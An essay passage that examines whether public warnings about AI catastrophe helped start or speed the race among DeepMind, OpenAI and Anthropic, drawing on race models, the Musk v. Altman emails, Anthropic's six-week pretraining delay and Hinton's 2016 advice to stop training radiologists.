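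The model assumes that every team already knows AI could cause a disaster, and the information it deals with is about capability. It therefore cannot show what happens when somebody warns the teams, although it is often cited as a reason for silence. It does suggest that a warning could do harm by persuading people that a rival's victory would be a catastrophe, which raises e, or by prompting someone to found another laboratory, which adds a team. A warning could also persuade a team to drop out, but the model does not include that possibility.

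*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which players deploy early no matter how large the possible catastrophe is, because they lose a lot by coming second and the catastrophe would hit everyone regardless of who caused it. If real developers reasoned this way, warnings of danger would not start or stop a race.

### DeepMind

Shane Legg, one of DeepMind's three founders, told TIME about reading *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, while working as a software engineer. The book led him to predict a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028 and later to return to university to study AI. Kurzweil is an optimist, so a hopeful forecast drew Legg to AI. Legg also took the risks seriously and went on to lead DeepMind's technical work on AGI safety.

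People who worried about AI helped DeepMind find funding. Demis Hassabis, one of its founders, spent a year trying to get an invitation to the 2010 Singularity Summit, according to 1843 magazine's *DeepMind and Google*. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute ran the conference, and Hassabis wanted to speak briefly with Peter Thiel, the investor who paid for it. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky with helping to introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

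But Thiel was not investing out of fear of AI. At the previous year's summit, he had said he was less worried about a robot uprising than about the technology taking too long to arrive. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who does fear AI, played a smaller part than people often assume. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he wrote that his fund had joined only the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company.

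DeepMind would probably have found another backer soon. A LessWrong *Book review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, reports that Thiel liked the investment in 2010 partly because it was contrarian, but by late 2012 thought the company too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Google bought DeepMind in 2014.

### OpenAI

The evidence is stronger for OpenAI, because Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company made its founders' emails public. A LessWrong user collected them in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. On 25 May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google" to develop it first, and he proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later he added that safety should be "a first-class requirement".

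Altman clearly knew about the warnings. In a blog post three months before that email, he had recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, which argues at length that such machines could destroy humanity. But he also believed that somebody would build the technology regardless, so his fear led him to plan to build it.

Musk has told the story differently. Testifying in April 2026, he said that AI "could kill us all" and traced OpenAI's origin to an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over machines (Fortune, 2026). *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) places that quarrel at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. If that date is right, the quarrel came too late to be the origin, because Musk had already replied "Agree on all" to Altman's outline of the new laboratory on 24 June.

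Fear of a rival also affected how much the founders spent. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook. By OpenAI's account in Fortune (2024), the non-profit raised less than $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from others. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everybody who had joined, and OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries by $100,000 each. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and told the company to offer recruits more. According to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*, he worried that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship". This competition over salaries resembles Merton's picture of two nations arming against each other.

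Emails sent while people were making a decision are better evidence than testimony eleven years later. They are still biased, because Altman was trying to win over a rich backer known to fear AI and had reason to dwell on that fear. The trial did not establish anyone's real motives. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

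Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is therefore partly credible. Altman wrote from firsthand knowledge that Yudkowsky got "many of us" interested in AGI and was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. His claim that nobody did more to speed up AGI is much harder to defend, given how many people invented the methods or paid for the computers. He also made it during a public argument with a critic of his company.

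### Anthropic

The danger of AI was part of the case for founding Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls entering the field in 2014 to speed up medical research, then becoming worried enough to work on AI's risks by 2016. The theory behind Anthropic was that a careful company could set an example and that competition for staff and customers would make others follow, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". As evidence, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies then became much more interested in the practice.

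Amodei concedes that the strategy works better for the leading company, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He believes the record justifies the tradeoff, but he has not measured the safety gained or the time lost, and he is judging his own company. In the race model, Anthropic is an extra team, which its founders hoped to offset by changing what the other teams consider normal.

### Talk of a race

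Someone who believes the warning that AI could kill everyone, whoever builds it, has a reason to hold back. If they also believe the warning that a rival will have it first, they have a reason to hurry. Musk and Altman believed both warnings and acted on the second.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, were concerned that talk of a race could by itself encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. They also recognised that the rhetoric reflected real changes, such as companies competing for a small pool of researchers and China announcing that it meant to lead the world in AI. Because the talk and the rivalry grow together, it is hard to tell how much of the rivalry the talk has caused.

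In a small example from the OpenAI emails, Musk forwarded a news story about China's plan on 21 July 2017 and suggested that it might be "another reason to change course". Greg Brockman, another founder, agreed and sketched a path from non-profit to for-profit company to government project. Eight days earlier, Brockman had told a colleague that Musk thought a non-profit might no longer be the right structure. The story therefore gave them one more argument for a change they were already considering, although the exchange, read alone, looks as if the story pushed the laboratory towards a race.

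In November 2024, a commission advising the US Congress on China recommended a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, Ó hÉigeartaigh (2025) argued that there was little evidence China was racing to AGI at the time, and that American talk of a race could start one. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that when one country races, its opponents become more likely to race too, which undermines the usual excuse that they will race anyway.

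*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the reason for racing to build superintelligence is also a reason not to. A government would race because it believed that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. A rival that believed this too would have good reason to go to war before it lost the race. Anyone who repeats this premise to win support for a national project is therefore also telling rivals that they have much to fear from it.

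A writer can describe the danger without naming a rival, but readers may think of one themselves. Amodei writes that pausing AI development is infeasible and that authoritarian states must not build it first. Altman made the same argument in a 2015 email, with Google as the rival. A warning is more likely to slow people who reason this way if it also gives them reason to think others can be stopped, as the warning about mirror bacteria did.

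### What would have happened anyway

Large companies were already spending heavily on AI, and Google had reason to want better software even without warnings that AI could end the world. In February 2016 Brockman listed what OpenAI's recruits could earn elsewhere, including about $800,000 a year for one researcher at Facebook. In July 2017 OpenAI had 55 employees and 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI. Its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, estimated that Google's main AI group had about 100,000 of these chips.

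Sutskever also thought that the basic ideas behind neural networks had been right for decades and had needed only faster computers. If so, when powerful AI arrives depends largely on when the computing becomes affordable, and how much an unusually eager laboratory speeds it up depends on how quickly costs fall. Sutskever expected hardware to get ten times faster each year. At that rate, a laboratory that spends ten times as much as anybody else would get a result only one year early. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years instead, the same spending would bring the result forward by more than six years. The cost also falls when researchers invent better methods.

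Altman's recollection supports the view that the founders made a difference. According to Fortune (2025), he told Bloomberg that AGI was so far outside the mainstream in 2014 that people were afraid to talk to him about it. Very few people were trying to build it, and some of them had taken the idea from writers who feared it. Without the founders, companies would still have built better translation and image recognition. Laboratories devoted to AGI might have appeared some years later, but the emails cannot show how much later.

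### What the warnings slowed down

The same warnings led to most of the early research on making AI safe, including the work of teams at DeepMind and OpenAI. Some of that research also sped up the development of AI products. Researchers concerned with safety developed training on human feedback in 2017, and the method later helped turn a raw language model into ChatGPT. Warnings have also led to laws, such as one California passed in 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

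In November 2026 Anthropic went further and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (its parameters, which a thief could copy). StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei's announcement in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that the delay followed a September essay in which Amodei had called for slower development.

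In the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, as Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because research continues during the delay. Anthropic's other experiment, waiting 14 days before using a new model to improve its successors, would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if kept up throughout the period of rapid progress. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei wants the law to require, would postpone it by about two months.

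These are medians of very wide ranges, and the forecasters want a much longer pause. A delay can also improve security even if it does not change the date. Even so, the estimates help in weighing the concession about accelerating the field. If Anthropic's presence has brought dangerous capabilities forward by even a week, this delay does not make up for it. The company's defence has to rest on the safeguards it has developed and persuaded others to adopt.

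### The advice to stop training radiologists

Warnings about jobs are easier to check because governments and professional bodies count workers. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read medical scans better than doctors within five years, or perhaps ten. If students had followed the advice and the forecast had proved wrong, patients would have faced a shortage of radiologists.

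Some medical students did hesitate to choose radiology. Gong, Nugent and colleagues (2019) surveyed 322 Canadian medical students, and 68% agreed that AI would reduce the demand for radiologists. About a sixth of those who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice said that anxiety about AI had put them off. Sit, Srinivasan and colleagues (2020) surveyed 484 students in the UK, and 49% said AI made them less likely to consider radiology. The researchers did not track which specialties the students went on to choose, and they could not separate the effect of Hinton's remark from that of everything else the students had heard about AI.

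Demand for radiologists kept growing. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* that American training programmes were offering a record 1,208 places, that vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and that the average radiologist earned $520,000, about 48% more than in 2015. AI had become good at many narrow tasks, but radiologists also talk to patients and colleagues, and hospitals order more scans when reading them gets faster. Any students the warning frightened away missed a good career and made the shortage slightly worse. Hinton told *The New York Times* in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.
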